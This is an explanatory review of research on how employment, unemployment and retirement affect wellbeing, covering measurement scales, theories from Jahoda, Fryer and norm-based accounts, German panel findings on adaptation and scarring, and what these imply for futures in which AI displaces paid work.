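# Work and Wellbeing: What the Studies Show and What They Imply for a Future with AI

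## The question, and how wellbeing is measured

Research on work and wellbeing concerns what a paid job does for a person besides bringing in money. Psychologists, sociologists and economists have studied this since the mass unemployment of the 1930s, mostly to learn how much harm recessions do and how retirement affects people. The research is now also relevant to a question about artificial intelligence (AI). If machines came to do much of what people now do for pay, and the income still reached everyone, would people be worse off?

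The answer is not obvious, because people who already live without jobs fare so differently. Those who are looking for work report much worse lives than people who have it, and lost income explains only part of the gap. Yet most retirees are content, and many people with jobs say they would stop working if they could afford to. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from the AI company Google DeepMind, compares several such groups, including the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and spouses who live on a partner's income. It attributes the differences to whether people chose to be without a job, whether something else in their lives supplies what a job would, and what their society expects and provides.

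How the harm of unemployment could be reduced depends on what causes it. If it came entirely from lack of money, a government could remove it by giving people money. If it came from losing what the psychologist Marie Jahoda called the latent benefits of a job, such as a timetable and the company of others, people would need a substitute for the job as well as the money. If it came mainly from being out of work where everyone expects able adults to have jobs, it might shrink as fewer people had them. All three explanations can be partly true, so the size of each effect matters as much as its existence.

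### Who counts as unemployed

Paid work means work for wages or profit. The term excludes housework, care of relatives and volunteering. Economists count people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for one and are looking for one. Everyone else without a job is "out of the labour force", including retirees, homemakers, students, people too ill to work, and people who would like a job but have stopped looking.

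Far more people are out of the labour force than unemployed. According to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026), 60.5% of Canadians of working age and above had jobs that month, and the unemployment rate was 6.4%. That rate is a share of the labour force (people with jobs plus the unemployed), not of all adults. It works out to about 1.4 million unemployed people, compared with some 12 million out of the labour force, so roughly nine in ten Canadians without a job were out of the labour force.

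A worker who loses a job to AI and then gives up looking is no longer counted as unemployed, just as if he or she had found another job. Canada's unemployment rate fell by 0.3 percentage points that November, or roughly 70,000 people, while the number of people with jobs rose by only 24,000. Unemployed people by definition want a job, so findings about their wellbeing may not apply to people who do not want one.

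### What researchers measure

"Wellbeing" covers several things that can change independently. Chan and colleagues distinguish the kinds below. The questions beside them are typical of what researchers ask.

| Measure | What it covers | Typical question or test |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | A person's overall judgement of their life | How satisfied are you with your life these days, from 0 to 10? |
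| Momentary mood | How good or bad a person feels during a particular hour or activity | How happy did you feel on your way to work this morning, from 0 to 6? |
| Sense of purpose | How far a person finds their life meaningful and worthwhile | How worthwhile are the things you do in your life, from 0 to 10? |
| Mental distress | Symptoms of depression, anxiety and strain | Have you recently lost sleep over worry? |
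| Physical health | Illness, bodily functioning and length of life | Is your health excellent, very good, good, fair or poor? |
| Cognitive health | Memory, learning and reasoning | Repeat as many as you can of ten words that the interviewer has just read out. |

To answer a question about life satisfaction, people have to compare their life with some standard, and for many people that standard includes a job. Questions about mood do not require that comparison. In the Day Reconstruction Method, respondents divide the previous day into episodes, write down what they were doing and with whom, and rate how happy, tense or tired they felt in each. An unemployed man may rate his life a 5 while a neighbour who dislikes her job rates hers an 8, even if his day was about as pleasant as her day at work.

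The best-known measure of mental distress is the General Health Questionnaire (GHQ-12), which has twelve questions with four possible answers each. One common method scores each answer from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 36, and a higher total means more distress. Doctors use such questionnaires to identify people who may need help, but a high score is not a diagnosis.

All these questionnaires are limited because two people who feel the same may choose different numbers, and someone who has been out of work for years may have lowered their standards. Hospital records, death records and memory tests avoid this problem, but they don't capture most of what people mean by a good life.

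Data cannot settle which measure should count most. Someone who thinks a good life means feeling good will look at mood, while someone who thinks it means living up to one's own ideals will look at life satisfaction or purpose. The two could reach opposite conclusions from the same survey about whether a dull but respectable job is good for the person who has it.

### What an effect of 0.3 SD means

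Because these scales differ in length, researchers usually convert effects into standard deviations (SDs). One SD is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the population average.

In an example with invented round numbers, life satisfaction in a country averages 7.5 out of 10, with an SD of 2. An event that lowers it by 0.3 SD lowers it by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, to 6.9. On a GHQ-12 scale with an SD of 5, an effect of the same size is 1.5 points out of 36. If scores follow a bell curve, which real ones do only loosely, the event moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 38th. The scores of people who did and did not go through the event still overlap heavily. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who did not go through it will have the higher life satisfaction about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the event had no effect.

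An average also doesn't show how a loss is distributed. An average loss of 0.6 points could mean that everyone loses 0.6 points, or that three people in ten lose 2 points and the rest lose nothing, and a government would want to respond differently to each case. The size of the SD depends on whom researchers study. A fall of 0.6 points is 0.3 SD if the SD is 2 points, but 0.4 SD if it is 1.5. The same loss in points is therefore larger in SDs among similar people, such as the staff of one factory, than across a whole nation.

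### Selection, and the study designs that deal with it

People with and without jobs already differ in ways that affect their wellbeing, a problem researchers call selection. Suppose that people with jobs average 7.5 for life satisfaction and unemployed people average 6.0. The people who become unemployed may have been poorer, sicker or less happy beforehand, and depression can both lead people to lose their jobs and make it harder to find new ones. If the unemployed group averaged 6.8 while they still had jobs, their average fell by only 0.8 points with the job loss, and the other 0.7 points of the gap were there before. Selection can also make life without work look better than it is. People who retire early often have savings and good pensions, and some of their contentment may predate their retirement.

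A survey that questions a group of people once cannot easily separate these effects. Researchers have three better designs.

- In panel surveys, they question the same people year after year and compare each person's answers with that person's own earlier ones.
- In natural experiments, they study an event that changes people's work or income for reasons unconnected with those people, such as the closure of a whole factory or a lottery draw.
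- In randomised trials, they decide by lot who receives a job or a payment, so that the groups differ at the outset only by chance.

Each study design has weaknesses. A panel study can mislead if an illness causes both the job loss and the unhappiness in the same year. Factory closures affect particular towns and trades, whose people may suffer more or less than others would. Researchers can't ethically sack people at random, so the trials measure the effect of gaining a job, which may not be the reverse of the effect of losing one. Meta-analyses pool many studies, which reduces random error but does not remove a flaw that all the studies share.

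Nearly all this research compares people within societies where having a job is normal for working-age adults, so researchers have to infer how people would feel in a society where it was not.

### Five futures

How much that limit matters depends on what AI does to work. The five futures below are simplifications, and a country could pass through several of them or experience two at once.

- *Uneven displacement.* AI takes some people's jobs while most others keep theirs. Today's unemployed are the closest parallel, since those who lost their jobs would live among neighbours who still went to work.
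- *Shared abundance.* AI produces enough, and income is spread widely enough, that few people need to work. The money might come as a basic income, a regular cash payment to individuals with no duty to work, and some people would probably take jobs anyway.
- *Guaranteed jobs.* The state promises a paid job to anyone eligible who wants one, whether or not a private employer would offer it. The Gulf states come nearest to a precedent, since in 2001 most of them employed more than 60% of their national labour force in the public sector, as Chan and colleagues note.
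- *Much shorter hours.* Most adults keep a job, but the job takes up perhaps a day or two of the week. People would still have colleagues and an occupation to name when asked, and the open question is how few hours are enough to preserve whatever good a job does.
- *Dependence.* People no longer earn their living and rely for it on the state or on the owners of AI. They might live comfortably for as long as the provision lasted, but they would have little power to bargain or to leave if it got worse, much like a spouse with no income.

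### What AI has done to employment so far

By late 2026 none of these futures had arrived, and researchers disagreed about whether uneven displacement had begun among the young. In payroll records covering millions of American workers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. The 19% is a gap between two groups, not a count of lost jobs, and Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected AI as the explanation for the 16% gap reported in an earlier version of the paper. In France, a study by the central bank and the business school HEC found a similar pattern. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least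 exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). But Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, the central bank's own account, add that total employment at firms with heavy AI use did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

Statistics Canada's economists found "no broad evidence" of such an effect. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that the hiring rate for workers under 30 fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs where AI could more easily replace people (from 3.2% to 3%). Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author, pointed to tariffs, immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic as competing causes. Part of the disagreement may come from what each team counted, since the Americans measured how many young people had jobs and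 the French and Canadians measured hiring. The effects that do appear are mainly in hiring. The Bank of Canada likewise found that unemployed people had more trouble getting highly exposed jobs, while workers in those jobs lost or left them about as often as anyone else. If that pattern holds, AI will first harm young people who can't get hired, and most research on layoffs doesn't cover them.

Forecasts of AI's effect on employment differ because AI can take over workers' tasks but can also raise productivity, which may lower prices and so increase demand for workers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) judges the net effect still uncertain. Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will eventually be able to do, and those who expect it to perform most economic tasks have less reason to count on new demand for human labour.

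## What theories say work gives people and costs them

Whether losing their jobs to AI would be bad for people depends on what jobs give them, and researchers have four main theories about this. All four predict that unemployed people with no other income are usually worse off than people with jobs, so finding this doesn't show which theory is right. The theories make different predictions about people who have an income without a job, whose experience would be the most relevant if AI brought shared abundance.

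### Work as a cost

In the model of labour supply that economics students learn, people dislike working and do it for the pay. The economist Daniel Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, traces the idea back to Adam Smith, who called work "toil and trouble". A simple version is

U = u(wh + y) − v(h)

Here U is wellbeing, w the hourly wage, h the hours worked, and y any income that arrives without work. The function u gives the value of what the person can buy, and v gives how much they mind the effort and lost free time. People add hours until another hour's pay is worth no more to them than the effort and free time it takes. If y rises, each extra pound or dollar matters less to them, so they work fewer hours.

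Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man's wage adds 1 point to his life satisfaction and the effort of earning it takes away 0.4. Losing his job leaves him 0.6 points worse off, or 0.4 points better off if he keeps the pay. In this model, a layoff can never hurt more than the loss of income alone would, because the free time is always worth something. That conflicts with the finding that lost income explains only part of the gap in life satisfaction between unemployed people and people with jobs.

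Few economists believe the model literally. Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that "man rapidly degenerates unless he has some hard work to do". Susskind quotes several leading labour economists who now say much the same in public, though their formal models still treat work as a burden. This simplification did little harm while economists used the models mainly to study wages and hours. They could change the model so that the first hours of work raise wellbeing and only later hours lower it, but it still would not explain why the first hours are good for people.

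### Jahoda's latent benefits

Jahoda's theory grew out of her research in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in the Great Depression. She borrowed the sociologist Robert Merton's distinction between an institution's manifest function, which people intend, and its latent functions, which are unplanned by-products. The manifest function of a job is earning a living, and Jahoda listed five latent ones. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) explains them roughly as follows:

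- *Time structure.* School and then work accustom people to timetables that others set. Most people can't build a timetable of their own when a layoff removes the old one, and Jahoda and her co-authors called the unemployed villagers' free time a "tragic gift".
- *Social contact.* A job brings people together regularly with others from outside the family, whose habits and opinions differ from their own.
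- *Shared purpose.* People with jobs take part in projects larger than themselves and can feel useful to others.
- *Status.* Almost any job earns more respect than unemployment does. People also tend to make the standing of their occupation part of their idea of who they are.
- *Regular activity.* Jahoda thought that people drift into idleness unless someone else sets them goals.

She accepted that hobbies, religion and volunteering provide some of these things, but claimed that no institution in an industrial society except employment provides all of them, often enough, to nearly everyone. This is partly because people need to earn. They can skip choir practice when they don't feel like going, but they still go to work because they need the pay, and they get a timetable and company as a result. If she was right, a basic income could weaken the latent benefits even as it replaced the wage.

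Jahoda is less clear about whether people would always need these things. Burchell and Wood, in *Unemployment and well-being*, find two answers in her writing. The first is that all people have these needs, and that societies without employers met them through ritual, religion and community life. The second is that school and family create the needs by teaching children to be punctual and to fill the day. If the needs are universal, a society with little paid work would have to build other institutions to meet them. If upbringing creates them, they might fade in a generation raised differently, though that would not help adults who lose their jobs now.

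Critics also objected that Jahoda treated all jobs as equally good, though she conceded that a timetable can be too rigid and a job's status too low. The psychologist Peter Warr developed this point in 1987 by comparing the good features of a job to vitamins. Too little of any of them harms people, and beyond a certain amount, more does no good. Too much of some, such as demands and social contact, does harm, as too much vitamin A does. Evidence for this pattern is mixed. Burchell and Wood describe a study of 1,437 Dutch nurses and nursing assistants in which autonomy and support from colleagues fit the pattern, but the harm from job demands rose in a straight line.

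### Fryer's reply: poverty and lost control

The psychologist David Fryer argued in 1986 that Jahoda had made unemployed people look too passive, as if they could not cope once nobody told them what to do. In Fryer's account, people naturally plan and pursue goals, and unemployment stops them because they have little money and don't know when they will have more. In *Neoliberal austerity and unemployment* (2014), Fryer and Stambe summarise this as "poverty and powerlessness, especially over the future". They add that many rich people manage very well without the supposed psychological benefits of a job.

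Fryer's critics say the contrast with Jahoda is too sharp. Burchell and Wood point out that Jahoda put income first among the functions of employment. She also used income to explain why the unemployed Welsh miners she studied in 1937–38 suffered less than the people of Marienthal, since the miners' benefits were larger and did not run out. She later accepted that people are both active and passive, and suggested that personal control was a sixth latent benefit.

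*Reversing the Negative Experience of Unemployment* (Sage, 2017) cites research showing that unemployed people report low wellbeing even in Europe's most generous welfare states. This is evidence against low income as the whole explanation, because generous benefits should then remove most of the harm. It is weaker evidence against lost control as the explanation, because people still can't plan if a generous benefit stops after a year or an official can withdraw it.

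### Testing Jahoda against Fryer

In *The relative effects of deprivation of the latent and manifest benefits*, Peter Creed and Sharon Macintyre (2001) tested the two theories together by asking 248 unemployed people about their wellbeing, money troubles and access to each latent benefit. Financial strain was the best predictor of wellbeing. All five latent benefits also helped to predict it, with status the most important, followed by time structure and shared purpose. So the results partly supported both theories. But the study included only unemployed people, so it gives limited evidence about why they do worse than people with jobs. Financial strain is also partly a feeling, and someone who is depressed may worry more about the same bank balance.

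Paul and colleagues pooled many such studies. The first column below is the average gap in each benefit between employed and unemployed people. The second is how many SDs better a person's mental health tends to be if they have one SD more of that benefit and the same amount of the other five. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how much each benefit contributes to the gap in mental health.

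| Benefit of a job | Gap, employed minus unemployed (SD) | Link with mental health | Product (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Regular activity | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The products add up to about 0.45 SD. Money accounts for a little under a third of that, so replacing an unemployed person's lost income would help a good deal but leave most of the gap. This holds only if the links are causal, and most of the studies surveyed people only once. Depressed people often withdraw from company and routine, which would produce the same correlations. Burchell and Wood cite two studies that followed people over time. One surveyed Germans every six months and found that those whose latent benefits declined tended to have worse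 mental health six months later, but not after a year or more.

In *The Benefits of Work*, Aitken, Cannon and colleagues (2023) combined 90 sources covering 69,723 people. Money and the latent benefits other than activity statistically accounted for the whole effect of having a job on mental distress, but only part of its effect on life satisfaction. The rest may come from people without jobs failing to meet the standard by which they judge their lives.

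Retirees are harder for Jahoda's theory to explain. Paul and colleagues found that retired people had fewer of the latent benefits than employed people, by 0.70 SD overall, about as large as the gap for the unemployed. Retirees even reported less social contact than unemployed people. Paul and colleagues take this as support for Jahoda, because it suggests that jobs are the main source of the benefits. But most retirees are content, so lacking the benefits can't be enough to make people miserable. Retirees were better off than the unemployed in money (by 0.83 SD) and status (by 0.72 SD). The difference in money fits Fryer's theory, and the difference in status suggests that other people's expectations matter.

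### The norm to work

According to the norm theory, unemployment hurts because able adults are supposed to have jobs and the unemployed person does not. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton gave this a formal shape in 2000 by adding a term for identity to the usual equation:

U = u(wh + y) − v(h) + I

People sort themselves and others into social categories, and each category has its own rules. Identity raises the wellbeing of people who live up to the rules of their category and lowers it for those who don't. A working-age adult without a job breaks a rule, while a 70-year-old without one does not. So an unemployed person should feel better on the day they officially retire, even if their income and free time stay the same. Schöb (2021), in *Labor market policies, unemployment, and identity*, makes this prediction and reports that the life satisfaction of unemployed people rises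 when they retire.

The theory also implies that unemployment should hurt less where more people share it. Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, found this in a survey that followed the same people over seven waves. Unemployed people, especially men, reported better wellbeing when their partner, or more people in their household or region, were also out of work. A weaker norm could explain this, but so could the company of jobless partners and neighbours during the day. People may also blame themselves less for losing a job when many others have lost theirs.

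Norms also differ between countries and between groups. Sage cites a study in which unemployment harmed Swedish women more than Irish women. The researchers attributed the difference to Swedish women tying their identity more closely to paid work. Sage also notes that children, homemakers and the wealthy lack the latent benefits of a job but don't suffer as unemployed people do. Fryer has moved towards a similar view, and now argues with Stambe that benefit offices, politicians and psychologists help turn people without jobs into "the unemployed", a group that expects to be miserable.

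None of this rules out the other theories. Sage interviewed 12 unemployed people in England, who described losing the everyday functions of a job, the respect of others and control over their lives, and Sage concludes that the theories complement each other. The norm theory still distinctively implies that the harm from violating the norm of working would persist if AI displaced workers unevenly, but might fade if abundance were shared.

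### Work as a source of purpose

These theories predict how people will feel. They don't establish whether a life without paid work would be a good one, since someone could be content and still lack something valuable.

In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list four things that work offers and money can't buy: excellence at something, contribution to society, community, and recognition from others. The last three resemble items on Jahoda's list, but excellence does not appear there. Excellence may also matter to wellbeing. Paul and colleagues cite a study in which unemployed people who found jobs felt more competent, and the change affected their mental health. Gheaus and Herzog argue that the distribution of these goods, like that of income, is a matter of justice, partly because most people must work for a living and have little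 time to find the goods elsewhere. That would no longer be true under shared abundance, so their argument would give no reason to preserve paid jobs if people could find the same goods in other ways.

Catholic social teaching makes a stronger claim, that human beings have a calling to work. In the encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981), Pope John Paul II wrote that what work does for the worker matters more than what it produces, and that people become more fully human through work, even when it is hard. Pope Francis wrote in *Laudato Si'* (2015) that giving money to the poor should be a temporary measure, and that the aim should be for them to live with dignity through work. He also warned against increasingly replacing human work with technology. Leo XIV, who became pope in 2025, said he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI now posed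 new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI.

"Work" in this tradition includes unpaid work. John Paul II counted the labour of women who run homes and bring up children, often without recognition. A society in which people had a secure income and cared for relatives and neighbours might therefore satisfy much of what he asked for, but it would not if machines did the caring too.

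### Freedom from work

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, and that people could then meet their needs with very few hours of work. Incomes in rich countries have grown about as fast as he expected, but working hours have fallen much less than he predicted. Keynes welcomed the prospect of a world with little work, but he expected the change to cause a general "nervous breakdown" like that of well-off wives in England and America who had lost their traditional tasks and could find nothing to replace them. To ease the transition, he suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. Like Jahoda, he thought the people of his day needed work, but he regarded the need as an old habit that humanity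 could gradually unlearn.

In his essay *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that landowners and employers had taught the poor that work was a duty in order to live off their labor. He imagined a factory whose workers make all the pins the world needs in eight hours a day. Then an invention lets each worker make twice as many. Russell wrote that in a sensible world everyone would work four hours and nothing else would change, but in the actual world half the workers lose their jobs while the rest work as long as before. He hoped people would use their free time to study, paint and take part in public life, and thought they preferred passive amusements because their jobs wore them out.

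Another philosopher, John Danaher, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that most paid work is bad for most people and that the way labour markets are organised makes it hard to improve. Employers have too much power over workers, pay is insecure and unequal, and jobs take over the rest of life. Danaher therefore welcomes the end of work, but worries that if machines also become the best scientists and carers, people will lose chances to achieve something that matters, outside work as well as in it. Danaher suggests that people could find achievement in games and other pursuits whose difficulty they choose for themselves. Someone who agrees with Gheaus and Herzog could accept that these pursuits offer excellence and community but still object that winning a game contributes little to society.

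None of these writers recommends a life without worthwhile activity, and even the Catholic tradition does not insist that such activity be paid. They disagree mainly about whether most people would take it up if nothing obliged them to. Russell was confident that they would, given some education, while Jahoda thought that only a few could manage without a structure that others impose.

### Whether the tie between work and meaning is recent and local

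Susskind argues that the link between paid work and a meaningful life varies greatly across time and place. In ancient Greece, Plato's *Laws* forbade citizens to practise a craft. Aristotle thought a craftsman's life ignoble and wrote that the best state would not make a craftsman a citizen. He cited a Theban law that barred people from office until they had kept out of trade for ten years. These writers show that a society can honour people for not working, but they belonged to an elite that lived on the labour of slaves and craftsmen, so we can't infer from them what craftsmen thought of their own work.

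How much work seems to matter in modern surveys depends on the question. Susskind cites a survey of 17 rich countries in which only a quarter of adults mentioned their job or career when asked what gives their life meaning, although work was among the three most common answers in 12 of the countries. In an American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% agreed that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. People may believe that others need a job for purpose and dignity but think first of their families when describing their own lives.

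Susskind concludes that work can give a life meaning but is not necessary for it. The evidence supports this for individuals, since many people find meaning without a job. The evidence is weaker for whole societies, because none has yet been both rich and mostly without work.

### What each theory predicts

The table shows what the four theories predict for people who have an income without needing a job, compared with the same people in ordinary jobs. The laid-off worker still receives full pay but did not choose to leave. The volunteer is of working age, lives on other income and helps out several days a week. The laid-off worker is the best test of the cost theory, because only that theory predicts a clear gain for this person. The retiree is the best case for distinguishing Jahoda's theory from the norm theory.

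| Theory | Lottery winner who quits | Laid-off worker on full pay | Retiree with a good pension | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work is a cost | Better off | Better off, with the same income and more free time | Better off | Better off, and free to stop |
| Latent benefits (Jahoda) | Worse off without a substitute for the job | Worse off | Worse off, much like the unemployed | Partly protected, but with less status and less pressure to turn up |
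| Poverty and lost control (Fryer) | Better off, with more control over the future | Little harm if the pay is secure, more if it could stop | Little harm | Little harm if the income is secure |
| Norm to work | Somewhat worse off, unless wealth excuses them | Worse off, but less so where many others are jobless | No loss, and a gain for those who were unemployed before | Worse off, unless others count volunteering as work |

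## Surveys that follow people into and out of unemployment

The four theories differ over how much of the harm of unemployment comes from losing money, whether people can get used to being unemployed, and whether the harm depends on how many others are out of work. Panel surveys provide evidence on all three points, much of it from the German Socio-Economic Panel, whose members have rated their satisfaction with life every year since 1984.

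### Comparing people with their earlier selves

Researchers typically fit an equation of this kind:

LS(it) = a(i) + b·U(it) + c·ln y(it) + d·X(it) + e(it)

- LS(it) is the life satisfaction, from 0 to 10, that person i reports in year t.
- a(i) is that person's own usual level. It absorbs everything about them that stays the same over the years, such as a gloomy temperament or a poor childhood.
- U(it) is 1 if the person is unemployed that year and 0 if not, so b is the change in life satisfaction that goes with being unemployed.
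- y(it) is household income and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes a 10% rise count the same for rich and poor. Doubling a household's income adds about 0.7 × c points.
- X(it) stands for the controls, which are other things that change over time, such as health, marriage and age, and d for their effects.
- e(it) is whatever else influenced the answer.

Suppose a man answers 7, 7, 6 and 7 in four yearly interviews, and a gloomier woman answers 5, 5, 4 and 5. Both were unemployed only at the third interview. Both cases point to a b of −1, and a(i) absorbs the two-point difference between them. Someone who was unemployed at all four interviews adds nothing to the estimate of b, since there is no year without unemployment to compare.

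The equation can't remove trouble that began shortly before the job loss, and such trouble is common. *A meta-analysis of unemployment risk factors for middle-aged workers* (Shiri, Poutanen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 19 studies covering 374,585 people. Workers with depressive symptoms became unemployed at a 42% higher rate than other workers, and workers with little control over how they did their jobs became unemployed at a 30% higher rate.

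Life satisfaction also starts to fall before the job ends. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used about 130,000 yearly answers from people aged 16 to 60 in the German panel, covering 1984 to 2003. Men who would be unemployed within a year were already 0.27 points less satisfied while still in work, with smaller signs of decline up to four years ahead. Women's satisfaction fell clearly only in the last year, by 0.23 points. If these people saw the layoff coming, the early decline is part of the harm, and a comparison with the previous year's answer misses it. But a comparison with earlier, happier years overstates the harm of unemployment if something else was already going wrong.

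### How much money would make up for it

Dividing b by c gives an estimate of how much extra income would leave an unemployed person as satisfied as before. If, for illustration, b is −0.6 and c is 0.2, income must rise until 0.2 × ln(new income ÷ old income) equals 0.6. The logarithm is then 3, so the new income must be e³, or about twenty, times the old one. A household that lived on 2,500 a month would need about 50,000.

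We can use the same numbers to estimate how much of the harm comes from lost income. If unemployment cuts household income by 40%, the lost income accounts for a change of 0.2 × ln 0.6, or about −0.1 points, which is about 15% of the total fall of 0.7 points. Winkelmann and Winkelmann found a similar split in real panel data in *Unemployment*, attributing 7% to 15% of the harm to lost income. They concluded that creating jobs does more good than compensating the unemployed with cash.

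Such figures are less precise than they look, because c sits inside an exponential and small errors in it change the result greatly. With c = 0.1 the household above would need about 400 times its old income, and with c = 0.4 only four and a half times. Estimates of c are probably too low, because people misreport their incomes and many yearly changes in income are temporary, which gives people little reason to rate their lives differently. Clark and colleagues' results for men also vary widely. An extra 1,000 a month of household income goes with 0.003 more points of life satisfaction in one equation and 0.021 more in another, which covers only men with jobs. Making up for a one-point loss would take about 330,000 a month by the first estimate and about 48,000 by the second. No survey contains enough unemployed people with incomes like these to check either figure.

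Another problem is that b includes worry about future income. The equation includes this year's income but not next year's, so if a man can pay the rent now but fears losing his flat in the spring, his worry counts as non-financial harm, though Fryer would call it financial. The estimates suggest that replacing a year's lost pay would leave most of the harm in place, but they don't show how much would remain if people had a secure income for life, which a basic income under shared abundance would have to provide.

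### How large the harm is

The most cited estimate comes from *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009), which combined 237 studies that surveyed people once with 87 that followed them over time. On average, unemployed people's mental health was 0.51 standard deviations worse than that of people with jobs. About 34% of the unemployed had psychological problems, compared with 16% of the employed.

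Much of the 0.51 SD seems to have been there before the job loss. Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing*, report that Paul and Moser found an effect of 0.19 SD when they looked only at people moving into unemployment. Sterud, Lunde and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, found the same effect in 38 studies that followed people over time. On a GHQ-12 scale with an SD of 5, that is about one point out of 36. Sterud and colleagues also found that symptoms fell by 0.19 to 0.27 SD when people found work again. The recovery is about as large as the original harm, which is some evidence that unemployment causes the distress, though the team rated the certainty of all these results as low. Paul and Moser suspected that earlier studies of this kind had understated the harm, because people tend to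 report fewer symptoms the second time they fill in a questionnaire.

Gedikli and colleagues pooled 29 studies that followed people in rich countries. Unemployed people were 0.25 SD less satisfied with their lives than employed people, and their mental health was 0.22 SD worse. The average effect across all measures was 0.32 SD, but they estimate that the true effect in most settings lies between zero and 0.69 SD. Forecasts that apply a single average to every country and every kind of worker are therefore unreliable.

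They also tested whether low wellbeing or unemployment came first. The statistical model that best fitted the data included effects in both directions, and low wellbeing predicted later unemployment more strongly than the reverse. Paul and Moser, by contrast, had found that people with poor mental health were only slightly more likely to lose jobs or fail to find them. The newer model was based on a handful of studies and measured whether people were unemployed at a given time, not whether they had lost a job, so it can't settle the question. Layoffs unrelated to the worker, such as factory closures, provide a better test.

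### Whether people get used to it

In the German panel, Clark and colleagues found that the death of a husband or wife at first lowered life satisfaction more than unemployment did, but that most of the effect had gone after two years. They also concluded that people adapted fully to marriage and divorce. To see whether people adapted to unemployment, they replaced the single term U with six, one for each length of time without work. The table shows, in points on the 0 to 10 scale, how much less satisfied the same people were when unemployed than when out of the labour force, with income and health held equal.

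| Time unemployed | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.76 | −0.53 |
| 1 to 2 years | −0.78 | −0.34 |
| 2 to 3 years | −0.59 | −0.34 |
| 3 to 4 years | −0.67 | −0.49 |
| 4 to 5 years | −0.85 | −0.34 (not significant) |
| 5 years or more | −0.52 | −0.15 (not significant) |

Men with jobs were a further 0.23 points more satisfied than men out of the labour force, so the gap between having a job and being newly unemployed was about one point. That is roughly 0.55 SD in this sample, and slightly more than the 0.8-point difference associated with major health problems. The figures in the men's column hardly shrink towards zero as unemployment continues, which suggests that men got used to it very little, if at all. The estimate for five years or more is imprecise because few people stayed unemployed that long, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.9 to −0.1.

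The figures may even overstate how far people adapt. In his earlier work on norms, Clark found that the people whose wellbeing fell most when they lost their jobs were less likely to stay unemployed. The group still looking for work after several years therefore includes more of the people whom unemployment hurt least, so its average wellbeing would rise even if no one felt better.

Gedikli and colleagues found a much larger gap for people unemployed for more than a year or two, 0.76 SD against 0.32 SD overall, and concluded that the harm grows with time. They suggest this is because job hunting uses up money, energy and hope, often without any return. But many of the studies they pooled compared the long-term unemployed with employed people who may have been happier to begin with, and the gap dropped to 0.53 SD when they left out the less reliable estimates. The German results are better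 evidence because they follow individuals, and they suggest that the harm persists at about the same level rather than growing steadily. *The Impact of Employment Transitions on Subjective Well-Being* (Hurd, Rohwedder and Tassot, 2015) also found no adaptation among Americans who were unemployed around the time of the Great Recession.

Yearly interviews can't show what happens in the first weeks of unemployment. Lawes and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, questioned people more often and found no immediate change in mood or sense of purpose when they became unemployed. Their wellbeing stayed generally stable over the following months. The German panel shows a lasting loss of life satisfaction, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people feel worse from day to day.

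### Whether it leaves scars

Researchers use "scarring" to mean harm that continues after someone finds a new job. *Getting a Job, Again* (Rauf, 2021) argued that earlier studies exaggerated it because they gave too much weight to long spells of unemployment, dated job changes inaccurately, stopped following people too early and did not always allow for the way wellbeing changes with age. Rauf used 17 years of month-by-month job histories from Americans of prime working age. Within two years of finding work, their wellbeing had returned towards the path it was on before they became unemployed, however long they had been out of work.

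Eberl, Collischon and Wolbring (2022), in *Subjective Well-Being Scarring Through Unemployment*, came to the opposite conclusion for Germany. People there were still less satisfied at least five years after returning to work, including both men and women and those who had been unemployed only briefly. Chan and colleagues say the German team used the same methods as Rauf, but Eberl names method as one possible reason for the difference, according to his university's summary, *Unemployment has a lasting negative effect on mental health* (FAU, 2022). The other possible reason he gives is that losing a job carries more stigma in Germany, where the law makes dismissal difficult and rare, than in America, where firms hire and fire more freely.

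National culture can't be the whole explanation, because researchers also disagree about the United States. Hurd and colleagues found no scars there, but the sociologist Cristobal Young reported on The Society Pages that a new job makes up for only about two-thirds of the emotional harm of losing the old one.

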